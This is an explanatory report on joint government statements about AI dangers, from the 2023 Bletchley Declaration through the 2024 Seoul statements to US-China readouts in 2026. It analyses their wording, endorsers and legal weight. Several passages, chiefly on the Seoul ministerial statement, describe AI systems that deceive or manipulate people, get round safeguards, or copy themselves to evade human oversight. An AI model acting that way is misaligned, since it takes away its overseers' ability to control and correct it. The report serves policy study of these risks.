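# Government statements on the dangers of AI, from Bletchley in 2023 to Paris in 2025

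## What these statements are and how governments endorse them

Since November 2023, governments have endorsed a series of joint statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), none of which is a treaty. Most come from international summits held first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The rest come from the United Nations General Assembly and from meetings between the presidents of the United States and China.

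In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in affirming a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Fifteen months later in Paris, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contained the word "risks" once, about AI's effect on "information integrity". China endorsed that statement too. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it, as Business Standard (2025) reported. In November 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, told Donald Trump that their two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*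 (2026).

In order, these statements seem to move from alarm to calm and back to alarm. Governments' views of the danger may have changed in the same way, but the wording alone doesn't establish this, because a government may accept or strike out a phrase for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it thinks AI is. Some of those reasons come from the form of the text and the way officials produce it.

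### The forms, and what each binds a state to

A summit declaration is a text that several governments endorse together, usually at the end of the meeting. Endorsement can involve little formality. The list of states under the Bletchley Declaration is headed "The countries represented were", and New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024, through a line below the list. The Paris list is even less formal. Its 73 entries include the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumer organisation, and Estonia appears twice.

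Such texts create no legal obligations. *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a US State Department paper, says that whether a document is binding depends on the parties' intention, which lawyers infer from the wording, and that the title does not settle the question. The wording of the AI texts clearly shows that the governments did not intend to be legally bound. At Bletchley they "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" companies to be transparent, and promise to act "as appropriate".

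The general legal test for whether an agreement is binding gets hard to apply when the parties want others to take their words seriously, as Oscar Schachter pointed out in *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*. He noted that lawyers drew conflicting conclusions about the Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War. According to a United Nations record of its 2025 session, the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, was still asking its members how best to identify the signs that separate a treaty from a non-binding agreement. In June 2026, Fife (2026) presented five provisionally adopted draft conclusions on the subject when introducing a report of the Commission's drafting committee. The Paris statement is easy to classify because the European Commission had told EU member states beforehand that it would be a "non-binding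 instrument".

Breaking a political commitment can still have consequences. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a private association of international lawyers, took the view that an injured state may respond by any means that international law does not prohibit. The Council of Europe's *Indirect legal effects of non-binding instruments* adds one narrow legal route, estoppel, under which a state may lose the right to reverse its position if another state has relied on it and would suffer from the reversal. It is hard to see who could rely in that way on a promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". In a report on a planned declaration about explosive weapons, Human Rights Watch claims that political declarations in general set standards and shape how states behave. Whether the AI texts have had any such effect can only be judged from how states have acted.

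A ministerial statement has the same legal weight as a leaders' declaration, but the people who endorse it are less senior. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced one of each, neither of which China endorsed. The Australian government published both together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the declaration, and the next day ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative endorsed the longer and more specific statement.

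Hosts also publish texts of their own. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023*, British officials described what participants had discussed, and no other government had to approve each sentence. A second chair's text, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the governments that met AI companies on the second day at Bletchley. They are the same ten countries and the EU that endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration six months later. China took part in the wider Bletchley summit but was already absent from this smaller group.

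UN General Assembly resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations to member states. Sometimes the Assembly holds a recorded vote, which shows which states voted for, voted against or abstained. More often it adopts a text by consensus, which means only that no state asked for a vote. A consensus resolution therefore has the support of nearly every country but shows little about what any one member thinks. A state may reveal its actual view in its explanation of vote, where it puts the reason for its position on record.

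A readout, one government's own account of a meeting, is the weakest evidence of agreement. Each government usually publishes its own, and the two don't have to match. *US presidency* (Mulrenan, 2026) noted that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, each side referred to agreements that the other did not immediately confirm. Even when both sides use the same phrase, they can use it differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two readouts and concluded that Washington was advertising deals while Beijing was advertising a doctrine. In Xinhua's November report, Xi bases the same relationship on "respect" as well as "fairness and reciprocity".

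### How a summit text comes about

The host government writes a draft and sends it to the other delegations. They propose changes and, by diplomatic custom, put square brackets around words they cannot yet accept. Before the summit, the delegations have to either accept or delete each bracketed phrase. Meanwhile, officials clear the text at home with the ministries that have an interest in it.

The EU's endorsement process for the Paris summit is unusually well documented. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission announced in November 2024 that it meant to endorse the summit's statements, and the Council authorised it to negotiate them on 2 December. The Commission showed drafts to a working party of member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, took written comments, and submitted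 a revised final version on 4 February. The member states then voted in writing, and the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all of them had approved by the evening of 6 February.

The Council's secretariat circulated the text again on 7 February, as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with the number of participating countries still marked "XX". In this version the signatories claim to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published statement they instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other international forums. The change is small, but it came after 27 governments had voted. Somebody evidently preferred not to endorse a mapping, though neither version shows who or why.

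If a phrase appears in such a statement, every endorser could accept it. A missing phrase is harder to interpret, because one delegation may have objected, the host may have wanted a summit about something else, or nobody may have thought of it. Outsiders mostly have to guess. For example, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) left the previous year's references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization out of its 2025 declaration. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that analysts saw Washington's influence in this, even though Trump had not attended the leaders' summit. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the omission.

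### Which AI, and which harm

The summit texts are largely about frontier AI, which the Bletchley governments defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included specialised systems that could do similar harm. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the same wording covers more powerful systems in 2026 than it did in 2023.

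The harms fall into three kinds, and the texts differ in which of them they include.

- Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. The ministers in Seoul gave the example of a model that helps non-state actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons.
- An accident is harm from a system that fails or errs although nobody meant any harm. Participants at Bletchley discussed whether governments should set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise".
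- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop or correct. At Bletchley the phrase was "unintended issues of control"; in Seoul the ministers wrote of systems that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

A failure counts as an accident rather than a loss of control if people can still step in, for example when operators switch off a faulty system.

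Misuse is the easiest harm for rival governments to name together because the culprit is a third party. In May 2026, for example, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Loss of control is harder to name because a government that does so concedes that its own country's leading companies might build the hazard.

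A statement can also name a harm without assessing it. A threat assessment is a government's judgement of which harms are likely, how severe they would be, and who or what would cause them. The Bletchley phrase about catastrophic harm includes the word "potential" but no probability, so a government that puts the chance at one in ten and one that puts it at one in a million could both endorse it honestly. According to the British chair, the participants at Bletchley found misuse and loss of control particularly pressing but still held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised".

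### Civil and military uses

A note at the head of the Paris statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only" and presents this as the approach of the earlier summits. The Bletchley Declaration has no such note, but the British chair recorded that military use was not the main subject there. The chair also pointed to the Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a separate series of meetings that the Netherlands and South Korea had started in February 2023. In Seoul, the ministers limited their undertaking on risk frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" frontier systems. We therefore cannot infer how much the endorsers worry about nuclear weapons from the absence of those weapons in a summit text.

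Washington and Beijing have discussed nuclear and military questions directly with each other. Here too, civil and military issues can be handled in parallel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, which implies no particular level of capability. A separate memorandum covered crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later in Shenzhen, the civil and military issues overlapped, at least in the American account. Bessent described an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve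 humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions.

| Date | Text | Form | Who stands behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | General Assembly resolution, by consensus | UN membership; the US proposed it |
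| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Leaders' declaration | Ten countries and the EU; US in, China out |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU; US in, China out |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | General Assembly resolution, by consensus | UN membership; China proposed it |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions | Paired readouts | US and China |
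| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris statement | Summit declaration | 58 countries by press count, and others; China in, US and UK out |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Summit declaration | Governments at the AI Impact Summit |
| May 2026 | Beijing agreement to open an AI dialogue | Separate accounts | US and China |
| September 2026 | Washington agreement on AI incidents | Paired readouts | US and China |
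| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen accounts of human control over AI | Separate accounts that differ | US and China |

Three questions apply to every line of the table: which harm the governments named, who endorsed the words, and what endorsing required of them. The third is the easiest to overlook. A government can endorse a statement that requires nothing of it, whatever it believes, which is why game theorists call such statements cheap talk. The EU's files on Paris contain a modest example of the difference a requirement can make. Italy voted for the whole statement with one reservation, writing that there were not enough details yet to decide whether to join a planned "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Although Italy had endorsed the text about the platform, it is not among the nine founding members listed in the published statement.

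## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

The British government chose the subject of the first AI summit before it had settled the guest list. On 4 September 2023 it published five objectives, the first of which was "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI", according to its chair's summary. Two representatives of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then began talks with other countries and leading AI companies, according to the government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Two weeks after publishing the objectives, the government announced that it had invited China. In October Tech Monitor reported that British officials were travelling the world to persuade governments to accept specific statements about AI risks.

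*How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, described the summit's organisers as under enormous time pressure to find impressive guests and an equally impressive agenda. The drafting of the Bletchley text seems to have left few public traces, whereas the Paris text of 2025 can be followed through several drafts in the EU's files. Outsiders can compare the Bletchley text with what the participants said and published at the time, but they can't see which delegation asked for which phrase.

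### Why Britain invited China, and who objected

VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* (2023) reported that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. A government written answer on the UK Parliament website gave the same reason and listed misuse "leading to biological or cyber-attacks" among the risks. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, went further in City A.M.'s *UK minister*. He thought it would be unsafe in itself for China to have one method of ensuring AI safety and the rest of the world another.

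None of these arguments depends on China having already agreed with Britain about the danger. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered six days before the summit, Sunak (2023) said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He soon added that "we don't have a shared understanding of the risks that we face".

The loudest objections to inviting China came from Sunak's own party. Days before the invitation, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to formally classify China as a "threat". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. According to the South China Morning Post, she wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by" agreements made at such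 a summit.

Allies also distanced themselves from the invitation to China. The American ambassador, Jane Hartley, told Reuters, in a story that NDTV carried, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US". Air Street Press, an investor's blog, repeated a report that the EU, the United States and Japan had all objected, but this account is second-hand and the blog itself opposed the invitation. In GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a group of experts raised the more practical worry that some topics might be discussed less freely with Chinese representatives in the room.

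China accepted its invitation but did not rule out withdrawing. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, still treated a last-minute withdrawal as possible. On 17 October the United States had tightened its controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing had protested.

### What China had written on its own

The day after the new chip controls, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. China then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The initiative is the best available baseline for comparing China's own position with the Bletchley Declaration, because Chinese officials wrote it alone and Xi announced it two weeks before China endorsed the declaration.

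The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that its governance "bears on the future of humanity". The ministry asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi used that last phrase with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. It had been standard Chinese policy language for three years by then, so his use of it isn't evidence that China was newly alarmed.

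Much of the initiative concerns power between states. China says all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which Chatham House took as an allusion to American policy. China also supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

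| Subject | China's initiative, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictability | "Unpredictable risks" | Capabilities "not fully understood" and "hard to predict" |
| Control | Developers should keep AI "under human control" | Risks may arise from "unintended issues of control" |
| Misuse | By terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals | "Intentional misuse", with no culprit named |
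| Worst case | None given | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Testing | Testing and assessment according to risk level | Safety testing and evaluations, especially by developers |
| Open source | In favour | Not mentioned |
| Technology and trade controls | Against | Not mentioned |
| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude", above all from major countries | Not mentioned |

The two texts overlap on unpredictability, control, misuse and testing. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson came even closer to the later wording on 18 October, referring to "hard-to-predict risks" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The match may be a coincidence, since the phrase is fairly common and this is a translation.

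At Bletchley, China agreed to a separate category of frontier AI and to the word "catastrophic", neither of which appears in the initiative. The declaration omits the parts of the initiative aimed at the United States, as would be expected, since the United States also endorsed it.

### Wu Zhaohui's two days

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. That summer he had told an AI conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to National Business Daily's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023). A photograph in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) shows him speaking at the opening session on 1 November while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, listen on stage.

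His speech followed the initiative closely. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall and Gordon (2023) reported that he defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had a right to develop and use the technology. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told them the second point alluded to the chip controls.

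Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a second Chinese participant, chaired a roundtable on sudden leaps in AI capability on the same day that a Chinese minister promoted open release. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries discussed with the chairs, records his group's warning that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to be dangerous. Zeng did not speak for Beijing, and his group was international, but the contrast is a reason not to assume there was a single Chinese view at Bletchley.

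Accounts differ on China's part in the leaders' meetings on the second day. Britain described the main meeting, which Sunak chaired, as one for "like-minded" governments and did not list China among them. Wu was missing from the group photograph. On 3 November his ministry said that he had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) also places him in the closed-door leaders' meetings. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes the final closed session, which Cuéllar attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and names no Chinese official there. It says that one of the topics was how best to engage China. There was more than one session on 2 November, so these accounts may describe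 different ones. Wu very probably attended something at ministerial level, but it is unclear exactly what.

The UK government's statement of 2 November on the testing agreement set out governments' plans to have frontier models tested before and after deployment for risks including those to national security, and to share results where they could do so securely. Ten countries and the EU took part. China did not, but Cuéllar wrote that 28 governments, including China, had signed a joint commitment on testing before release. The official list of participants and Reuters both contradict him, and he probably confused the agreement with the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers did little to prevent this confusion. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) told Parliament that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed to the summit's measures, including testing, but did not say who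 was missing.

It is unclear whether China refused to join the testing statement or was never asked. Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the proposal, which suggests that it had a choice. But the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said the day before that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions, and the statement refers to future work among governments "with aligned interests". Eighteen of the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration were missing from the testing statement, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and the Netherlands. China's absence is therefore weak evidence that it opposed safety testing, which it had called for in its own initiative. It is better evidence of limited trust between governments, since far fewer of them planned to compare test results on national security risks than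 agreed that such risks existed.

### The frontier paragraph, clause by clause

Most of the declaration is about AI in general: its benefits, its effect on public services, fairness, privacy, and help for developing countries. The claims about extreme danger are all in the fourth paragraph. After defining frontier AI, the governments said that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

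In AI research, alignment is the extent to which a system pursues what its developers or users want it to pursue. A misaligned system might follow its instructions too literally or work against the people in charge of it, and "issues of control" covers both cases. British officials used a blunter phrase elsewhere at the summit, where one roundtable was titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", and Sunak had spoken of humanity losing control of AI "completely". A government could endorse "issues of control" whether its worst fear was that outcome or a faulty program in a power station. The sentence is also tentative in two ways, since risks "may" arise from misuse that is only "potential".

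The Bletchley Declaration says these issues exist "in part" because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. It does not mention other causes, such as competition between companies or countries.

The governments then said they were "especially concerned" about such risks in areas "such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". This is the only place in the declaration where they say they are worried. The list of areas is the most specific part of the paragraph, but it leaves out who would do the harm.

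That omission probably made agreement possible. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, observed that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity seemed to cover only non-state actors. Many specialists in Washington worried about China itself stealing AI companies' secrets and conducting industrial espionage. CSIS thought that arguing about this with a Chinese delegation present would have defeated the purpose of inviting it.

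Each government could likewise endorse the word "disinformation" with the other in mind. China's initiative condemns using disinformation to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, while CSIS mentioned recent signs that the Chinese government was using generative AI for disinformation campaigns aimed at the United States. Biotechnology was easier to agree on, because an international convention already prohibits biological weapons and CSIS expected little disagreement about keeping AI from helping to make them.

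In the sentence that made the headlines, the governments wrote that the models' "most significant capabilities" had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. This commits governments to very little, because it gives no probability, date, mechanism or number of deaths and does not define "catastrophic". A more specific claim, invented here for comparison, would be "We judge it likely that within ten years a frontier model will help a terrorist group to kill more than 10,000 people." A government could be wrong about that, and other governments could dispute any of its details.

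Even so, a government that believed AI could be catastrophic only in the hands of malicious people could not honestly endorse the sentence, because it covers harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional". That phrase does not imply that a model might escape human control, since an ordinary accident is also unintentional. But it goes further than China's initiative, which identifies who might misuse AI but does not describe what could happen if control failed.

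The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", though both were used in discussions around the summit. On 26 October, Sunak had quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though he added that people need not lose sleep over it. According to the summary of the roundtable on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, current models pose no existential risk, but there was not enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. The group also considered that "potentially a pause" in some frontier development might be suitable. The British government published the summary, and no other government had to endorse it.

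Vice-President Kamala Harris of the United States, Britain's closest ally, applied the word "existential" to harm to individuals. In a speech at the US embassy in London, she asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, as CSIS reported. According to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the countries had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The journalist added the words "to humanity", which overstate the agreement because a catastrophe can be severe without threatening humanity.

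The governments said at the end of the paragraph that "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of what to do about them was "especially urgent."

### Qualifiers, and an understanding still to be built

In the rest of the declaration, the governments "resolve" to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and sustain a dialogue. None of these would require a government to restrict a company or disclose a test result. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice, and no body has the job of deciding what is appropriate.

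The Bletchley Declaration says that regulation could include "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", so the governments that signed it accepted that each of them might classify the risks differently. The clause may have been meant only to keep the summit text from conflicting with domestic law. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time, China had regulations of its own, and the United States relied on voluntary measures and a new executive order. Still, the clause makes it hard to cite the declaration as proof of a common threat assessment.

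The agenda at the end is even harder to reconcile with such a proof. Its first item is "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks", which implies that the governments did not yet have one. British accounts obscured this almost immediately. On 1 November, the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced an agreement "establishing a shared understanding". The next day, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the world had lacked one "until this week". The chair's summary, published the same day, more modestly credits the declaration with "an initial mutual understanding", and lists a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" among the problems identified before and during the summit.

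The participants at least responded to the gap by agreeing to support a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

### Who endorsed it

New Zealand endorsed the declaration on 23 October 2024, raising the total from 28 to 29 countries, plus the EU. Russia is not among them. Accounts from November 2023 give different figures for the summit itself. Hall and Ray wrote of 27 countries, while Henshall and Gordon gave 29, counting the EU as a country.

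Sunak said that every nation at the summit had "signed". The official page has no signatures or ministers' names, only a list of "countries represented", and the press release of 1 November uses both "endorsing" and "represented" for the same governments. It seems that a delegation endorsed the text by attending and not objecting. If so, a government's most important decision may have been whether to attend, since staying off the list once there would have been conspicuous.

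New Zealand is the exception, since it had no summit to attend and had to decide on its own to join. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, its minister Judith Collins began her explanation with AI's value for "productivity, innovation, and economic development". The declaration includes those aims too, so a government could join as easily for the opportunities in its first paragraph as for the risks in its fourth.

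### A first acknowledgement, or words loose enough for anyone

Sunak was triumphant on 2 November. He said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said Britain would never reach an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". Cuéllar, whose organisation had helped the British with parts of the summit, called it "a major diplomatic achievement". Hall and Ray were more critical of the summit, but also concluded that countries "across the ideological spectrum are worried" about harm from AI.

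The comparison with China's initiative supports this reading better than anything Sunak said. The initiative, which China wrote on its own in October, did not mention catastrophe, but in November China accepted the word and the claim that such harm could be unintentional. There were also signs of concern inside China. On 26 October, several Chinese academics, including the eminent computer scientist Andrew Yao, had joined a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that he would not be surprised if they had cleared it with officials first.

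China also endorsed a different paragraph of the declaration, which recognised that "the protection of human rights", fairness and privacy need attention. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall and Gordon that China was using its advanced computer vision research for surveillance at home, which was "somewhat counter" to the values it signs up to internationally. Few people would take China's endorsement of that paragraph as proof that Beijing and London mean the same thing by human rights, and its endorsement of the clause on catastrophic harm warrants the same caution until there is other evidence.

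The Chinese government's presentation of the summit shows little alarm about AI. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), reported from Bletchley on the day of the declaration, covers China's own initiative, the representation of developing countries and the equal importance of development and security. It mentions neither the declaration nor catastrophic harm. The reporter may have filed before the text was out, but the report still shows the delegation's priorities. China also had reasons to attend besides concern about AI's dangers. The day before the summit, the Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) quoted Chinese observers who took the invitation as proof of their country's importance. Drexel suggested that taking part in safety talks might give China more time to develop its own AI.

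Sceptics went further and argued that countries could agree on the text because it was vague. Hall and Ray, despite their praise, suspected that "nebulous long-term risks" were easier to unite 27 countries around than "fractious, seemingly intractable challenges" such as election disinformation. This is a good explanation of why rival governments accepted the most alarming sentence in the text, since they could warn of a future catastrophe with no named cause without accusing anyone of anything they were doing now. Drexel was harsher. He said that anyone who saw the United States and China "coming together on AI" at Bletchley was missing the larger picture, because the United States had just declared "something close to economic war" on China.

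But governments may share a real worry despite vague wording and hostile relations. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reminded Henshall and Gordon that Washington and Moscow had agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while on bad terms. Drexel replied that American diplomats had complained that China put its wider contest with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate change and space debris.

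Trager's example shows that such cooperation is possible, which fairly answers those who dismiss the declaration because of the chip controls, but it doesn't show that cooperation had begun at Bletchley. The 1968 treaty gave its parties obligations that they could keep or break, so their later conduct was informative. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration and then did nothing would be hard to accuse of breaking it. The sceptics are right that the wording proves little about what Beijing believed, but it does show that in November 2023 Beijing was willing to join Washington in endorsing a sentence about catastrophic harm that it had not included in its own statement two weeks earlier.

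## The 2024 Seoul statement without China and the UN resolutions with it

At the second summit, held in Seoul six months after Bletchley, ministers described the dangers of AI in more detail, especially weapons and loss of control. Chinese officials took part in the talks, but China did not endorse the ministers' statement.

Between March and July 2024, the United States and China each proposed a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly and sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both by consensus. Neither resolution mentions weapons or systems that escape human control.

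In the 2024 texts, governments either named a threat precisely or had China's endorsement, but not both. They may have to choose between the two, but there are only a few texts, and they differ in much besides their precision.

### The severe risks in the ministers' statement

In paragraph 1.2 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as published by the Australian government, the ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that companies develop in their countries and that could pose severe risks. These evaluations are tests by somebody other than the model's developer. The ministers also accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them. An assessor might consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and where people use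 it.

In paragraph 1.3, the ministers in Seoul wrote that a severe risk could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The word "meaningfully" presumably excludes a model that only repeats what is in a textbook. At Bletchley, governments had said only that they were especially concerned about areas such as biotechnology. The Seoul ministers also cited the conventions against chemical and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which has obliged states since 2004 to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

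Paragraph 1.4 deals with loss of control. The ministers described the severe risk as a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". It might do this by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. A system that replicates autonomously copies itself to other computers, where the people responsible for it may be unable to switch it off.

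The difference between capability and propensity matters more for deception than for weapons. A model that can help make a nerve agent is dangerous once a malicious person has it, because that person supplies the intention. A model that can deceive its overseers is dangerous in this sense only if it also tends to do so. So the ministers needed both words, and they used the term "misalignment" later in the same paragraph. Bletchley's "issues of control" could describe an ordinary faulty program, but paragraph 1.4 could not, because such a program doesn't deceive its overseers.

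The ministers still worded the paragraph cautiously. They wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, and called for more empirical data on systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They gave no probabilities or dates. They also replaced Bletchley's "catastrophic" with "severe", which they did not define. The Seoul statement is therefore more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about how harm might happen, but milder about how bad it might be.

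### The thresholds promised before Paris

In paragraph W3, the ministers in effect set themselves the task of defining "severe". They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025, which gave them just under nine months.

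British officials made the Seoul statement sound firmer than it was. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", but the statement expressed only an ambition to develop proposals for thresholds.

Aviation offers an example of such a threshold. American regulators require that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. For AI, regulators could also base thresholds on what a model can do or how much computing power went into training it, instead of the probability of harm. A "red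 line" would rule out a capability regardless of its safeguards.

Much of the public work on AI risk thresholds after Seoul went through the OECD. It held a public consultation and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October 2024 (OECD, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*). It also surveyed experts with researchers in Oxford and at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part and were asked how far they agreed with 98 statements.

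The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They were divided on questions the ministers needed answered, such as how to set a particular threshold and how many there should be. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool, given how hard the risks are to measure. Schuett and colleagues cautioned that their survey may have made thresholds look desirable by asking so much about them. They published the results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

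Three days before that summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, held a two-hour session outside Paris on thresholds. The OECD's announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, mentioned the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed on in Seoul. But it described the subject as "an ongoing international conversation" about whether thresholds could be useful, so the organisers evidently had no government proposals to present.

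Some participants at the session said AI could not simply copy aviation, because there is little data on past AI incidents and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways for anyone to estimate the risk easily. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it. The OECD's account ends with open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold. It proposes no thresholds, and the Paris statement doesn't contain any either.

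Governments may have exchanged proposals in private, but none seems to have become public by the time of the summit. However, the day before the ministers endorsed their statement, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. By the time the OECD wrote up the session, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all published frameworks containing thresholds. Developers often set these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity and for autonomous behaviour, so they cover many of the same risks as paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4. Companies had therefore set most of the thresholds that existed by the Paris summit for themselves, an arrangement that most of the surveyed experts did not want.

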